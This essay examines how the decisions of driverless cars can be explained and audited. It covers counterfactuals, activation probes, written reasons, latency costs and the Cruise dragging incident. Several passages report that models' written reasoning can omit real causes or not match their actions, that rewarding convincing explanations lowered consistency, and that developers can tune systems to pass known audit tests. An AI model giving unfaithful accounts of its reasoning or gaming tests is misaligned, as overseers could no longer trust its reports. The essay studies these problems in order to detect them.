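This score depends heavily on which variations the tester tries. Suppose the tester shortens the explanation to the two strongest factors, width and contrast. It still predicts all nine labels correctly, so its fidelity is 100 percent. But it implies that lidar points are irrelevant, when ten more of them would have led the system to label the original pole an obstacle. A fidelity score therefore means little unless the company also reports which variations it tested.

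### Finding the nearest input that changes the result

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of what would have had to be different for the result to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), turned the search for one into an optimization problem. For an original input x and a desired result y′, they look for a new input x′ that solves

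min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term is a penalty for missing the desired result, and the second is the distance between the new input, x′, and the original. The computer solves for x′, increases λ to raise the penalty, and repeats until the result is close enough to the desired one. Unlike training, this search changes the input and leaves the model's weights fixed.

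The result depends on how one measures distance. The paper suggests adding up the absolute change in each input, divided by that input's median absolute deviation (the typical distance of its values from their median). A change then counts for less if the input varies a lot. Adding up absolute changes also tends to produce answers that alter only a few inputs, which are easier to understand.

In the pole example, suppose the median absolute deviations are 10 for width, 20 for contrast and 20 for lidar points. The pole needs ten more points to count as an obstacle. There are three ways to get there by changing a single input:

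- a width of 23.3 cm, at a distance of 3.3 / 10 = 0.33
- a contrast of 35 percent, at a distance of 5 / 20 = 0.25
- 40 lidar points, at a distance of 10 / 20 = 0.5

The second change is the smallest, and no combination of changes is smaller. The explanation is therefore that the classifier would have labeled the pole an obstacle if its contrast had been 35 percent instead of 30.

That is true, but it omits width, which also mattered. Wachter and colleagues warn of a more serious case. If a counterfactual changes an applicant's race, the decision depended on race, but a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race was irrelevant. They recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, which the computer can find by starting the search from different random points.

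Counterfactuals are harder to use with images, because the smallest change that gives an image a new label is often barely visible and spread over many pixels. Researchers call this an adversarial perturbation and use it to fool classifiers. It would be accurate but useless to tell an injured person that the car would have stopped if several thousand pixels had been slightly brighter. The 2017 paper says that counterfactuals need more research before anyone can rely on them for images.

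For cars, it is more practical to search through scenes than pixels. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) first identifies which elements of a failed scenario have to change, then alters only those to find the nearest scenario without the failure. It judges the results by whether they avoid the failure, how similar they are to the original and how long the search took. In one comparison, each method was allowed 400 simulation runs.

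### What a company has to prepare in advance

The pole example was easy because its inputs already had names. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that a company generally has to train a system to translate real sensor data into named terms, using a large amount of data in which people have recorded both the raw input and the matching term.

Producing an explanation is harder when a term becomes relevant only after the event, as often happens in a lawsuit. Suppose a car hits someone in a wheelchair, and the question is whether the software is worse at recognizing wheelchair users. If nobody labeled wheelchairs in the company's data, the company can't answer from its records and has to collect and label new examples. The group suggests that a company could sometimes train a substitute measure quickly, or that the two sides could agree on one, perhaps through a third party. Courts can also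 deal with missing information, for example by drawing conclusions against the side that could have supplied it.

None of the methods can reconstruct a decision if the data is gone. A person can usually give reasons for a decision later, even without notes, though the reasons may be unreliable. An AI system can store its inputs, intermediate steps and outputs exactly, but its designers may have reasons to delete them, including privacy and storage costs. For a car, the company also needs to keep the software version that was driving. Replaying Waymo's school bus incidents with an earlier release, for example, would presumably have shown nothing wrong.

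### When there are no labels to read

With an end-to-end model, the logs may contain little readable information. The other methods still work in principle, since they only require changing the input and observing the output. But they treat everything from camera to steering as one step. They might show that the car would have stopped for a wider pole, but not whether it failed to detect the narrow one or detected it and treated it as harmless. Recent work tries to recover these intermediate steps in several ways.

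A developer can train the model to produce readable outputs alongside its driving, as Waymo does. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) lists "rationales & text tokens" as well as objects among the model's outputs, and these would give an investigator more to log.

Another way is to look for concepts in the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) used CARLA to create sets of images that differed in only one respect, such as whether there was a pedestrian. It then trained linear probes, very simple classifiers, to tell the images apart using only the activations. If a probe succeeds, the activations contain that information in an accessible form.

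In tests on five small models that process images and text, including one adapted for driving, the probes detected a pedestrian almost perfectly at 5 to 20 meters, but less well at 30 to 50. They mostly failed to tell whether the pedestrian was facing left or right. That information would help predict whether someone is about to cross, although a moving car could also work out a person's direction from several images in a row.

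The probes also separate two kinds of failure. In what Theodoridis and colleagues call perceptual failure, the information never reaches the end of the model in usable form. In cognitive failure, the information is there but the model still gives the wrong answer. Waymo left nearly the same question open in its account of the collisions with chains and gates. The models in this study answered questions about pictures and did not drive, so the method has yet to be shown to work on a real crash.

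Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, examined two end-to-end models that plan driving paths. They used a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that breaks activations down into components, only a few of which are active at a time. To find out what a component represents, they looked at the scenes that activated it most. Several responded to a car ahead. These strongly influenced the model's collision scores when a proposed path was likely to hit that car, as they should. But the model was also partly relying on a coincidence in its training data. The same components influenced its score for obeying traffic lights, probably because a car close in front often means that there is an intersection.

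The researchers then switched off three components that seemed harmful. The overall driving score rose from 0.50 to 0.59, compared with 0.52 for the model without the autoencoder. The car stayed on the drivable road more reliably but made less progress. This test is better evidence than a plausible name for a component, because it shows that the components affected the driving. Still, Motzkus and Bernhard say that giving every component a clear meaning is generally not feasible. Both this method and linear probes also need access to the model's activations, so the company or someone it trusts has to carry them out, even if the public sees only the findings.

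A model can also generate a written reason for its decision. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, generates a short text that links a driving decision to its causes, and then a path that depends on the text. To create the training examples, human annotators first watched the two seconds before a decision and marked whatever might influence it. They then watched the next six seconds, chose the decision from a fixed list, such as yielding or changing lanes, and wrote a reason using only what they had already marked. This prevented the reason from citing events that happened after the decision.

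Even so, the text may not contain everything that shaped the path. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the part that generates the path uses the model's internal record of the camera images and the car's recent motion as well as the written reason. The car could therefore brake for something the text does not mention. In *Hint-AD*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier systems whose explanations had no connection to the driving software's intermediate outputs, calling them merely "declarative".

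A system's written reason may not be the real one, so it needs separate testing. One way to start is with questions whose answers can be checked. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) describes a truck parked on the opposite side of the road and asks a model whether it could have kept going without steering if the truck had drifted half a lane toward the center. The model must answer yes or no and give the positions it would drive through over the next second and a half. If it answers that it would have had to steer but plots a straight line, its answer does not match its planned path.

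## How can anyone tell whether the explanation is true?

An explanation produced with a method such as LIME may misdescribe what the system did even if everyone involved is honest. It may also be wrong when the method is sound, because the company holds most of the evidence and may leave out the most damaging part.

### When the methods disagree

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable when the two sides have opposing interests. An engineer debugging a model wants the most informative explanation, but a bank that has refused someone a loan would prefer one that the applicant can't contest. Post-hoc methods leave many choices open, and often nobody can show which choice is right, so the bank can pick whichever explanation suits it without stating anything false.

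To show how much explanations of the same prediction can differ, the researchers applied four methods, including LIME, to one model's prediction about one person, based on 12 inputs from an income dataset. One method, SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs, gave the first input a lot of weight. Another, DiCE, which uses counterfactuals, gave the most weight to the ninth. On a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, a common type of model had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person.

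All of those counterfactuals can be true. In the invented pole example, a change in width, contrast or lidar points would have been enough on its own to change the outcome. A company could therefore mention only the contrast if it wanted to blame the pole's owner, or only the lidar points if it wanted to blame its lidar supplier.

A plausible explanation is also weak evidence that the model works. On a breast cancer dataset, Bordt and colleagues compared a classifier that was 96 percent accurate with the same classifier trained on random labels. The two classifiers' SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart.

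The researchers conclude that a complicated model generally has no unique "true internal reason" for a decision. This is convincing for questions about how much each input contributed, since there is no single way to define a contribution. It is less convincing for questions like whether the car would have missed the pole if the map had shown a road edge, because that has a definite answer for a given software version and scene, although a simulator may get it wrong. The criticism also applies much less to the NTSB's account of the Tempe crash, which relied mostly on logged labels and on rules that Uber's engineers had written. It applies fully to any account of why a neural network gave a pole a low damage score.

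Bordt and colleagues point out that an examiner can't check an explanation without being able to query the system. They think an examiner with that access should ignore the explanation and look for bad behavior directly. That is good advice for finding discrimination in lending, which is a pattern across many decisions. But a crash is a single event, and there are too many possible street scenes to test them all, so even a biased explanation helps by giving the examiner somewhere to start.

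### Do written reasons reflect the real ones?

Some driving models write out a reason for each decision. Such a reason can be unfaithful if it includes something that was not part of the model's real reasoning or leaves out something that affected the answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) warns models about both problems in one of its prompts.

Researchers test for omissions by adding a hint to a question, such as a claim that an authority figure favors answer B. If the model switches to B but never mentions the hint, it has left out a real cause of its answer. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), early experiments of this kind found that hints systematically influenced models that never mentioned them. A later test found that three reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering, were substantially more faithful than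 ordinary models, but it used only one kind of hint and one set of exam questions.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) examined individual steps in the written reasoning of 16 models as they judged whether a text was positive or negative and solved math word problems. A step counts as necessary if the answer depends on it. For general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18 percent of steps were necessary. The share was 54 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the math problems. For Grok-4 in its reasoning mode, it was 1.4 percent on the positive-or-negative task, lower than in its ordinary mode.

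A low score does not prove that the reasons were false. If two steps make the same point, removing either one may change nothing. A model may also be able to recognize a complaint without writing anything down. But if the answer would have been the same without the text, the text is poor evidence of what caused the answer.

*Position* (2026) describes a test that would suit driving better. The tester changes the factors described as decisive in the model's written reasoning and checks whether the model's behavior changes accordingly. For example, if the written reasoning gives a pedestrian as the reason for yielding, the tester can remove the pedestrian from the simulation and see whether the car still yields.

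Checking only that the reasoning matches the answer is easier but less informative. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) used another AI model to do this for models that answer questions about images. In one case, the answer was correct but the reasoning didn't support it. This check cannot detect reasoning that agrees with the answer but played no part in producing it.

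### What Cruise left out

On the night of October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in a Nissan struck a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the light. The impact threw her in front of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM). The Cruise car hit her at about 19 mph and stopped, then almost immediately started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet.

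Cruise (2024) released two reports it had commissioned. The engineering firm Exponent examined the technical cause, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had told regulators.

Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid hitting the woman. It would have had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact, which is when she landed in its lane. The dragging had a different explanation:

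1. After the impact, the software used its tracking data to work out which part of the car had been hit. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors that supplied this data could see only the woman's raised leg, which pointed toward the next lane. The software wrongly concluded that she was beside the car.
2. It therefore treated the collision as a side impact, for which it was designed to pull over instead of making an emergency stop.
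3. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop. But its map had the edge of that lane mislabeled, so it drove on.
4. The car finally stopped because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction.

Exponent also ruled out misclassification, an obvious possible cause of the dragging. The software had repeatedly stopped classifying the woman as a pedestrian, much as Uber's had in Tempe, but after a collision Cruise's software treated everything other than a vehicle as if it were a pedestrian.

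This is a good outcome-level explanation, but regulators had to wait for even the basic facts. The table combines Quinn Emanuel's timeline with the one in NHTSA's *Consent Order*.

| Date and time | What Cruise did | Did it disclose the dragging? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 3, 3:45 a.m. | An engineer posted a message to colleagues | Yes, internally |
| 10:30 a.m. | Met NHTSA | No; the video cut out before that part |
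| 11:30 a.m. | Met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | No; connection problems disrupted the video |
| 1:40 p.m. | Sent NHTSA the full video | Only in the video |
| 2:37 p.m. | Filed its one-day report with NHTSA | No |
| 3:30 p.m. | Met San Francisco police, fire and transport officials | Yes, after they saw it in the video |
| October 10 or 11 (accounts differ) | Filed its ten-day report with NHTSA | No |
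| November 3 | Filed an updated report with NHTSA | Yes |

NHTSA explicitly asks for "post-crash details" on its form. Cruise had left the one-day report to a paralegal, who said he did not know about the dragging, although more than 100 of his colleagues did. The employees who met regulators had planned to show the video without explaining it. When it failed to play properly, they did not describe the missing part.

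NHTSA objected only to what the reports omitted. A fidelity score would not have caught the omissions, because it measures only whether the explanation given matches the system. Because its form had already specified what the reports must cover, NHTSA could show that they were incomplete.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars, Fortune (2024) reported. Its chief executive resigned and the company laid off 24 percent of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty. NHTSA later closed its defect investigation, noting that the recall was meant to correct how the cars behaved after a collision and that Cruise had ceased operations.

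Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but no regulators. It blamed poor leadership and mistakes of judgment, and found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company agreed to a $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. The admission is a reason for caution about investigations that a company pays for, although it was negotiated and does not prove that Quinn Emanuel was wrong.

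Smith (2024) also noticed that Quinn Emanuel's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but includes nothing about GM's, although GM was also a client. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and wrote that it could not guarantee the data was accurate or complete. The public version of Exponent's report also has large redactions to protect confidential business information.

### What an outsider can test

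One way to test an explanation is to see whether it predicts what the system does in new situations. Exponent's account implies that the Cruise car would have made an emergency stop if the software had placed the woman in front of it, and would have stayed where it was if the map had been right. An outsider could ask for simulations of both, and then try a case that Exponent did not discuss, such as a fallen cyclist with only one wheel visible to the lidar.

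The outsider should choose the variations and keep them secret until the company has committed to an explanation. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that developers who know about a test can change how the system behaves on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

Checking an explanation also takes a fair number of tests. Suppose an explanation makes the wrong prediction in 5 percent of the relevant variations. The chance that 20 randomly chosen tests will all miss the problem is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. To get this below 5 percent, the outsider needs 59 tests.

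Another check is to have someone else replay the crash and see whether they get the same result. This requires the recording, a good simulator, and the exact software and map the car was using. Replaying the Cruise crash with a corrected map, for example, would probably not have reproduced the dragging.

Outsiders can't easily confirm that a company has supplied the right version. *KBF* (2026) offers a method for checking whether an online service is running the language model it advertises by comparing its answers with those of a reference model, though a mismatch does not prove which model is running. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) could not reproduce chatbots' behavior with the controls that their providers offer to developers. The finished products have additional layers, and an outsider can't tell which of them caused a difference. Cars also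 have additional layers, including maps and remote assistance. Cryptography may eventually let a company prove which version it ran without revealing the software.

Exponent had much better access than most outsiders get. It inspected the car, interviewed engineers and went through the recorded data frame by frame, using Cruise's own visualization tool. But reviewing what the software recorded is a weaker test than independently rerunning the software with something changed.

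An outsider can also compare the logs with other evidence. Cruise's software recorded a side impact, but the woman had been in front of the car, and a camera on its left side showed her legs the whole time it was dragging her. The log accurately recorded what the software had concluded, but that conclusion was wrong and was the main reason the car dragged her.

Outside evidence is also the best protection against omissions. A contractor's photographs of the Cruise crash showed a trail of blood along the car's path, so anyone who saw them could have worked out that the car had kept moving. But the photographs and the video belonged to Cruise, and the DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency. Police measurements, bystanders' videos and phone records are harder for a company to control, which matters because access to crash data can be in dispute, as in lawsuits against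 Tesla.

### How much access does a check require?

Casper and colleagues distinguish several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to the system and observe its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights. Outside-the-box access covers the context, such as documentation, training data and the results of internal tests.

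They argue that an auditor with only black-box access cannot show that a failure never happens, because there are too many possible inputs to test, and cannot study the system's components separately. A system can pass simple tests for discrimination even though its underlying reasoning is biased. Black-box explanations also often fail to identify which inputs caused a decision.

Their example of what white-box access adds is a chatbot that might flatter its users' political views. An auditor with black-box access can only collect sample conversations, while one with white-box access can check whether the model's internal activations reveal if the user is liberal or conservative. If they don't, the auditor has stronger evidence that the model will not adjust its answers to the user's politics.

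*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) replies that black-box access is the necessary minimum and is sometimes enough. It lets an auditor test the actual system on any input while exposing little of the design. New York City, for example, requires bias audits of hiring software that compare how often it selects people from different groups. An auditor can estimate these rates from the outputs alone. But the paper concedes that such tests would not necessarily reveal whether a model made a mistake "on a *specific instance*".

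Casper and colleagues have the better argument here, because a crash is a specific instance. But as in Tempe, a crash investigator usually needs the log most, not the weights. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classes logs as grey-box evidence and notes that a regulator who arrives after an incident typically has only black-box access. Anything more requires the cooperation of whoever holds the model.

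More recent work is cautious about how much white-box access adds. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites a finding that white-box methods for detecting deception were only slightly better than black-box ones, and it treats access as one factor to weigh alongside the auditor's data and computing power. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) does not claim that white-box access generally improves audits. As a control, its experiment gives reviewers internal evidence in the usual format but from the wrong case. If they found it just as helpful as evidence from the right case, they would be responding to the format rather than the content.

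The result also depends on who has the burden of proof. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that if an auditor presumes a system complies with the rules until the evidence shows otherwise, the company benefits from disclosing as little as possible. Reversing the presumption gives the company a reason to provide evidence. A regulator could likewise treat each explanation as unproven until it correctly predicts the results of tests the regulator has chosen. But this would also burden an honest company whose software is hard to explain.

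## What does explanation cost in speed, accuracy and productivity?

Doshi-Velez and colleagues write that explanations "are not free". They mention worries that the extra engineering would hold back innovation and that explainable systems would be less accurate. How much these worries matter depends on when the explanation must be produced. A car that has to write out a reason for every decision uses time and computing power on each one, and nobody will ever ask about almost all of them. If the company works out the reason after a crash instead, it needs stored data and staff time, but this doesn't slow the car's reactions.

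### The delay at every decision

The delay can be large in vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and text. Many of these models write a short reason before choosing a path. They write it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a longer reason causes a longer delay.

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* reports that its model took 29 milliseconds (ms) to produce a path without a written reason and 99 ms with one. The model spent the extra 70 ms writing 40 tokens. A car moving at 20 meters per second (about 45 mph) travels 1.4 m in that time. If a car braking at 7 m/s² would otherwise have stopped just short of a pedestrian, starting to brake 1.4 m later would make it hit them at about 10 mph.

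NVIDIA treats 100 ms as the typical limit for real-time driving, and its model only just meets it. Outside researchers have measured much longer delays. *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the successor, Alpamayo 1.5, took 717 ms on similar hardware, including 272 ms to write a reason of about 16 tokens. Part of the gap may come from the number of cameras, since the successor normally uses four and NVIDIA's own tests focused on two. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original model took about 4 seconds to produce one path on a DGX Spark, a small desktop machine.

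*RT-VLA* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest difference in speed between driving with and without language. SimLingo, a well-known research model, took 1,544 ms per frame with language, while its vision-only counterpart took 41 ms. The paper's own smaller model, also called RT-VLA and trained to imitate SimLingo, took 196 ms with language and 34 ms without.

| Model | Total time per decision | Time added by written reasons | Distance covered in the added time, at 20 m/s |
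| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA's test | 99 ms | 70 ms | 1.4 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 717 ms | 272 ms | 5.4 m |
| Alpamayo 1 on a desktop machine | About 4 s | 1.1 to 2 s | 22 to 40 m |
| SimLingo | 1,544 ms | About 1,500 ms | 30 m |
| RT-VLA | 196 ms | About 160 ms | 3.2 m |

A car with a slow model can travel farther than these distances before it responds. If a child steps out just after the cameras have captured a frame, the model may have to finish its current decision before it starts on one that includes the child. Alpamayo 1.5 could then need 1.4 seconds to respond, during which the car would travel 29 m.

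These times depend heavily on the hardware and code. *Commit2Drive* (2026) lists a driving model called ORION at about 1,106 ms in another group's test and 251 ms in its own test, which used a different graphics processor. Li and colleagues cut the time Alpamayo 1.5 took to generate reasons from 272 ms to 58 ms by using a small model to predict several tokens at once and the large model to check them. With other shortcuts, the total time fell to 151 ms, and the predicted paths were about as accurate as before. The time that explanation adds is therefore not fixed, and it is falling quickly.

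General-purpose models are much slower. In *DrivingBench* (2026), several of them drove a real Toyota Corolla, which kept moving while they reasoned. The median time to issue a motion command ranged from 4.9 seconds for OpenAI's Astra to 22.2 seconds for Anthropic's Fable. These times include all of the models' reasoning, most of which was presumably not meant to explain their actions to others.

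Few people have been exposed to these delays so far. NVIDIA tested Alpamayo-R1 in a car on city streets, but according to NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), the published Alpamayo models are meant to run in data centers, where developers use them to train smaller models for the car. NVIDIA expected the first production vehicles with such models around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

### Do written reasons improve the driving?

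A delay might be acceptable if a model that writes reasons also drives better. NVIDIA compared Alpamayo-R1 with a model trained on the same driving data without reasons. Across 75 difficult simulated scenes, the share in which the car left the road fell from 17 percent (±3 points) to 11 percent (±2 points). The share with close encounters with other road users fell from 4 percent to 3 percent, a difference of about one scene, which is well within the error margins. The average distance between incidents rose from 0.38 km to 0.50 km, but when NVIDIA excluded close encounters that were not the car's fault, it rose only from 0.86 km to 0.87 km.

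This is decent evidence that the reasons helped the car stay on the road, and weak evidence that they helped it avoid other people. It doesn't show whether the benefit came from writing the reason at the moment of decision or from training on reasons. If it came from training, the car could skip writing reasons and keep the benefit.

Several results suggest that the training is responsible. *CausalDriveBench* inserted contradictory reasons into Alpamayo 1.5, telling it in turn to brake hard, turn or accelerate in the same scene. The planned path hardly changed. The text had no measurable effect even when the researchers also removed the camera images and the record of the car's recent motion, which left the model with little else to go on. This makes it less likely that the model was just rightly ignoring unsuitable instructions, such as braking hard on a clear road.

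*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes an earlier study that trained models with and without written reasons and found that planning could remain strong without them. The earlier study described the reasons as a "byproduct rather than a causal mediator". Similarly, SimLingo had a driving score of 85.1, compared with 85.9 for its vision-only counterpart.

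*TacitVLA* (2026) trains a model on reasons for actions. The model can still write reasons after training, but the part that chooses actions never sees the text written for the current decision, so it doesn't have to wait for it. The model performed as well as a version that waits for the text, at up to 3.4 times lower latency, and better than the same model trained without reasons. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) attaches a small, fast driving module to a large language model. The module acts at every step, using the large model's most recent stored output.

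These designs save time by loosening the connection between the stated reason and the action. If the part that steers doesn't take the text as input, the text cannot have caused the steering, although both may come from the same internal state. Jeon and colleagues raise a similar objection to some other fast models, which compress their reasoning into a compact signal before it reaches the path planner. A person therefore can't rely on the readable version of that reasoning as an explanation of the path. A legal requirement to produce a reason at every decision could thus lead to fast cars that produce plausible text with little connection to how they drive.

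### Does a system have to be less accurate to be explainable?

Doshi-Velez and colleagues think there can be a trade-off, because a system that must always be explainable might reject a good solution that nobody can reduce to factors a person would understand. An engineer can similarly pass over the best option for one that is easier to defend. They suggest that where the unexplained version makes fewer errors overall, it might be better to use it and monitor the errors for unfairness.

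The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth. Her best evidence came from data with a limited number of meaningful variables, such as a person's age and criminal record. For example, a few short rules predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a secret commercial score used in US courts. Credit scoring uses similar data, so a lender who claims to need an opaque model should have to show that a simple one does worse.

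Rudin's argument is harder to apply to driving, because a camera image is millions of pixel values, none of which means much alone. No one has a short list of rules for turning those values into a safe path. For images, she pointed to neural networks with a structure that people can follow, which justify a label by comparing parts of a picture with known examples.

There is some evidence that driving models perform worse when they have to reason in words. *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that reasons without words, alternating between possible actions and predictions of what would follow from them. It ran faster and planned better paths than a model that reasoned in text. A rule requiring every decision to pass through written language would have excluded the better model. Its reasoning may still be partly readable, though.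 The model represents the actions it considers in the same code as its final actions, so a company could probably translate them into paths afterwards.

Rewarding a model for good explanations can also backfire. When NVIDIA trained Alpamayo-R1 further with a reward only for the quality of its reasons, another AI model's grade for them rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5. But the share of cases in which the reason matched the planned path fell from 62 to 53 percent, and the path became slightly less accurate. Adding a reward for consistency raised that share to 85 percent and made the path more accurate than it was before the further training. If regulators judge explanations by how convincing they are, they may well get the same results as the reward for quality alone.

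All of these drawbacks come from changing the system that drives, which an outcome-level explanation does not usually require. Huang and colleagues trained RT-VLA to drive, froze that part of the model, and then trained it to comment, so the commentary could not affect its driving score of 85.2. Replaying a crash with one object removed doesn't affect the original software either. Looking inside a model sometimes involves altering it. Motzkus and Bernhard's sparse autoencoder made the driving slightly worse at first, but a company can alter a copy instead.

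### Recording enough to explain later

A decision can be explained afterwards only if the data still exists. Wang, He and Shi (2025), in *AVS*, say that an autonomous vehicle can generate, for example, 14 terabytes of data a day, and that current onboard loggers store and retrieve it inefficiently. Keeping everything from a fleet of thousands would be very wasteful, and sending all of it over a mobile network is unrealistic.

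A company doesn't need to keep everything, though. NVIDIA's public driving dataset gives a rough size for a useful recording. Its 1,700 hours of driving, recorded by seven cameras, mostly with lidar and often with radar, take up 133 TB. That is 78 gigabytes (GB) an hour, or about 0.43 GB for each 20-second clip.

NHTSA expects companies to report around 5,425 crashes a year involving automated driving systems. One such clip of each crash would take up 2.4 TB a year nationwide, about a sixth of what Wang and colleagues' example vehicle generates in a day. A robotaxi may have more sensors than that vehicle, and an investigator may want clips that are less compressed and longer than 20 seconds. Even recordings ten times larger would fit on a few hard drives.

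Written reasons add almost nothing to the storage needed for sensor data. Ten 40-token reasons a second would take up roughly 6 megabytes an hour, less than a ten-thousandth of the sensor data. The company also has to keep each version of the software and map, but one copy can serve every car that used it.

It is hard to know which 20 seconds to keep. A car can detect a collision fairly easily, but when Waymo's cars drove past school buses with flashing lights, there was no collision, and the cars presumably did not flag the moment as important. Explaining why two similar cases turned out differently also requires a recording of the one that went well. Companies therefore need to hold data for a while before deleting it, and to keep a sample of uneventful driving. Both add to storage costs, but far less than keeping everything would.

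### What it costs in staff time

The best official figures are for reporting crashes to NHTSA. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), each report takes an engineer about an hour, and an engineering manager, a lawyer and a computer systems manager about 20 minutes each. At an average of $126.29 an hour, the two hours cost $252.58. NHTSA expects 110 companies to file 9,574 reports and updates a year, which would take 19,208 hours and cost about $2.4 million. These totals include reports on driver-assistance systems, which need a human driver. For automated driving systems alone, reporting would cost 67 companies around $1.4 million, or an average of $21,000 each.

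These estimates have changed a lot. NHTSA (2021) first expected 12,539 hours a year, then raised this to 31,319 after hearing from companies and counting several months of reports. The current figure is lower mainly because NHTSA has narrowed the rules and removed duplicate reports. The industry has won much of what it asked for. Auto Innovators (2021), the carmakers' trade association, wanted NHTSA to assume $120 an hour and to replace the one-day deadline for serious crashes with a five-day one. NHTSA now assumes slightly more than $120 and has dropped the one-day deadline. Some commenters still dispute the burden estimates, but NHTSA has kept them.

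A crash report is mostly an event record. It contains enough for NHTSA to decide whether to investigate, and the agency can request more information later. NHTSA rejected proposals to require reports of near misses, partly because of the burden. It also declined to require independent verification, which it said would add to the burden and delay the reports. The $252.58 therefore does not cover finding out why the software did what it did or having someone check the answer.

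Quinn Emanuel's investigation of Cruise is at the other extreme, but it was mainly about what the company had told regulators, and an ordinary explanation should take far less work. As a rough guess, suppose each explanation took 100 hours of staff time, which would cost about $12,600 at the same hourly rate. Explaining all 2,810 of the more serious crashes that NHTSA expects companies to report within five days would then cost about $35 million a year. That is far more than companies now spend on reports, but it would be manageable for an industry that builds fleets of robotaxis, and a regulator could reduce it by asking only about crashes that raise a new question.

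Doshi-Velez and colleagues worry that constant explanation would put smaller companies at a disadvantage. If explanations are required only after a crash, a small company pays less when it has fewer crashes. The fixed cost of a good simulator, a logging system and data labeled in human terms is a bigger problem for it. Some of these costs are falling. NVIDIA gives away its simulator's code and a tool that automatically labels driving clips with reasons. NVIDIA says the tool cuts the work from months to days. Training RT-VLA took 48 hours of graphics processor time, but it relied on SimLingo, which already existed.

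Explanations can also slow people down. Doshi-Velez and colleagues use the example of a doctor who explains every diagnosis to a colleague. The doctor might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients, which is why new doctors have to explain themselves and experienced ones mostly don't. A loan officer who has to read an AI system's reasons before approving each application would also work more slowly. Explanations hardly slow a driverless car, since nobody has to read them before it brakes.

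### Explaining only on demand

Producing explanations only when someone asks removes the delay on the road, the extra computing load in the car, and most of the pressure to choose a less capable design. The explanations still require recording, preparation and staff time, and they may still reduce secrecy.

RT-VLA is one version of this idea. The car drives without using language and stores its camera frames. After a failure, the language part of the model comments on the stored frames. Huang and colleagues show this for a missed turn, a red-light violation and a rear-end collision. But the comment on the collision mostly describes what happened: the car tried to follow the vehicle ahead, slowed down and failed to stop in time. The language part learned by imitating SimLingo's comments and written examples, so its comments may be reasonable accounts of the scene that don't reflect why RT-VLA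 drove as it did. Huang and colleagues graded the comments by how well they matched reference comments, which does not test for this problem.

More computing power does not solve the problem by itself. With no time limit, a company could use a much larger model to write the explanation. On NVIDIA's benchmark for reasoning about unfamiliar driving scenes, the general-purpose GPT-5.5 scored 0.502 and NVIDIA's own Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.433. But a model that is better at describing what a sensible driver would have considered may be no better at explaining what this car's software did.

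Rerunning the original software with something changed is safer, and it is practical even for a slow model. Alpamayo 1.5 would need about 143 seconds to process a 20-second scene at ten decisions a second. Running 400 variations would take one graphics processor about 16 hours, and testing every combination of ten objects would take about 41 hours. Generating the simulated images would take additional time. Since Alpamayo starts each path from random numbers, the log would have to include them, or the rerun might differ from the original just because the random numbers were different.

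On-demand explanation does not help if someone needs the reason before the car acts. *Alpamayo-R1* suggests that written reasons could allow safety checks during driving. For example, a monitor could reject a plan whose stated reason makes no sense. But the car would then have to wait for the explanation before acting, so the monitor would improve safety only if it prevented more crashes than the delay caused.

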